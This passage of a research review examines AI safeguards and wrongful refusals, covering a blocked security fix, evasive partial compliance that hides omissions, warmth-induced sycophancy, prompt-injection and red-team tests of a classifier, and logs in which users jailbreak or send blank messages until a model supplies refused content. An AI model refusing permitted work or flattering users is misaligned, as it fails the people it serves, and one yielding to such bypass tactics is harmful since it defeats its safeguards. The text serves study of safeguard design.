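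In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so it is hard to tell from this test how much protection auto mode adds. A test by Apollo Research is more informative. After Apollo found ways past the classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code and systems it was protecting. The classifier then missed 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%.

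When auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval. The user would then have to judge the most doubtful commands of the session, possibly after hours of not following the work.

### How people react to a refusal

The form of a refusal strongly affects how people rate it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people play users with a harmless or a harmful motive and rate a chatbot's prewritten replies. Participants disliked flat refusals most and much preferred partial compliance, which gives general information without the usable details and doesn't mention that anything is missing. Partial compliance reduced satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

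The participants' assigned motive made almost no difference, and they liked full answers best even when they were playing someone with a harmful purpose. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a safeguard should have been triggered. The study measured only what participants said they would do after a single exchange in an assigned role.

Partial compliance resembles OpenAI's safe completions, but safe-completion training teaches a model to explain when it refuses. In the version Zheng and colleagues tested, the model hides that it has left something out, much like Anthropic's short-lived hidden safeguard. A user may mistake a vague answer for the best one available. The ratings would not reveal this, because participants did not have to rely on the answers.

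In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 chatbot exchanges each. Explanations raised satisfaction with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They also did not trust a chatbot's other answers more when it sometimes refused. The chatbot refused because information was missing or conflicting, so the results may not apply to safety refusals. If they do, better explanations cannot make up for a high rate of mistaken refusals, and training a model on user ratings may teach it to answer when it should refuse.

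Records of real conversations show what people do as well as what they say. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, made use of the fact that chance affects a model's answers, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. The method estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T = 1 means that the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. Nobody can observe both for one conversation, so Kireyev estimated Y(0) from similar prompts that the model had answered.

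The study had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Simple comparisons can greatly overstate the effect, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue anyway. For one model, Koala-13b, adjusting for this shrank the gap from 21 points to 3. On a version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the likelihood of continuing by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. The smaller effect of long refusals agrees with the controlled studies, although the long refusals may have followed different prompts.

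When users continued a conversation after a refusal, 58% of their non-empty messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried jailbreak-style tactics. After an answer, only 6.5% of messages used such tactics. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank, which made the model try again. In a spot check, the model's new attempt often contained the content it had just refused to provide.

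Such persistence reduces the harm from false positives, but it also helps malicious users. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and come from public research platforms with many enthusiasts and testers, so Kireyev warns against applying the percentages to consumer products.

### Unequal effects on dialects, languages and groups

A low average false positive rate can hide wrongful blocks that fall mostly on one group, such as chemists or speakers of a particular dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found such gaps when it tested the safeguards of image generators on five English dialects. For one text filter, the dialect gap in blocking harmless prompts reached 28 percentage points in Chicano English. Typing errors of a comparable size did not explain the gap, so the filter seems to have reacted to the dialect and not just to unusual text. Without safeguards, the image generators treated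 the dialects much alike. The gaps varied widely, and there was almost none for Indian English.

Refusal training can similarly teach a model to respond to wording instead of intent. Training the classifier on harmless examples in the affected dialects would address the cause more directly than raising the threshold for everyone.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the chatbot model Gemma-3 gave evasive answers to 28.6% of prompts when the user's profile stated that they were Black, compared with 20.0% when it stated that they were white. Dialect alone did not cause this gap. Only 38 of the model's 1,743 failures to comply were flat refusals, and the white profile received the most of these. An audit that counted only flat refusals would therefore have missed nearly all the unequal treatment and could have wrongly found that the model treated the white profile worse. The experiment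 was controlled, but it tested only one model.

Speakers of some languages may also get less protection from harmful answers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that Claude and GPT models tended to be safer in English than in other languages, while Grok and DeepSeek showed the reverse. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that answers in African languages were more often both unsafe and badly written than answers in English. Bad writing can make a model look safer than it is, because a test may count a garbled answer as a refusal. Developers can find such gaps only by measuring misses, false positives and answer quality separately for each language.

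### Conversations with people in distress

A wrongful refusal can harm someone in distress beyond depriving them of an answer. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the respondents. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to neutral. The survey is too small to establish a difference between the groups, and only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal themselves.

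The interviews show how users can reach opposite judgements about safeguards. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice, and he felt that it was no longer on his side. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, became angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. A third considered a crisis line a poor substitute because she feared that calling could bring the police to her door.

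The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret a chatbot's answer. But one said that being given only a phone number could feel as if the AI was hanging up. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the resulting injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that the distress may increase the risk of physical harm. The argument is conceptual and gives no estimate of how often this happens.

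A flat refusal can be kinder than a softer one. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues felt shame when a chatbot told her that a subject was inappropriate, yet she came to prefer flat refusals to gentle changes of subject, since they at least let her know that a safeguard had been triggered. Zheng and colleagues' participants, who saw each reply once, preferred vaguer refusals. People who talk to the same chatbot for months may learn to recognise its evasions and trust it less.

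A chatbot that never withdraws its support carries the opposite risk, that it will agree with users when it shouldn't. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with the user. If someone in despair says that their family would be better off without them, agreeing could reinforce a dangerous belief. The training affected refusals inconsistently. On a set of medical questions, one Llama model's refusals fell from 633 to 50, while a Mistral model's rose from 60 to 91. Developers therefore can't assume that changing a model's tone will leave its safeguards unchanged.

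Participants in Tang and colleagues' study suggested ways to avoid both errors. The chatbot could explain its limits at the start, ask what a person means before it refuses, or let them keep talking while it restricts its own replies. Clinicians already assess suicide risk in steps, asking whether someone has a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts. The study did not test whether a chatbot could do this safely. Laws may also lead companies to use standard referrals. California, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

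Long conversations make these errors harder to prevent. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Suppose a model responds badly to 0.1% of distressed messages at the start of a conversation and to 1% late in a long one. A test of single messages would measure only the lower rate. But someone who sent 100 such messages late in the conversation would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one bad response, assuming the responses were independent. By then the person may also depend on the chatbot, which would make a sudden refusal more hurtful.

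### Do strict safeguards drive people to less guarded models?

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a software engineer describes almost the same problem as the engineer with the login bug. He asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. He objected to the waiting time, identity check and data retention that came with verified access, so he used GLM 5.3, an open-weights model, instead. It confirmed the flaw, fixed it and checked the repair.

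This anecdote from an angry customer shows that such switching happens, but not how often. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed similarly moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals about mental health, though not necessarily to a less guarded model.

The available usage data do not establish how many legitimate users strict safeguards drive to less guarded models. Kireyev's logs show whether people continued a conversation, so a user who stopped may have switched to another model, opened a new chat or lost interest. Kireyev also cites an older study of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress. Those failures were not safety refusals, and the study's figure does not measure where the customers went.

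A provider could measure part of a safeguard's effect on users by comparing those whose harmless requests scored just above a classifier's blocking threshold with those whose requests scored just below it. The two groups should be similar except that the first was blocked. If the blocked users returned less often over the following month, the safeguard would be the likely cause. To find out whether they had moved to a less guarded model, the provider would need a survey or data from other companies.

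Switching does not always make anyone less safe. The engineer in the post got his flaw fixed, and a weaker safeguard against hacking matters little when the user is honest. Switching is riskier if the new model is also more vulnerable to prompt injection, or if the user gives it broad permissions without a monitor. His other complaint, that criminals use unguarded models, is a stronger objection where those models are as capable as the guarded ones. GLM 5.3 could handle a one-line repair, but that is little evidence that it could help a criminal with the attacks Anthropic built its classifiers to stop.
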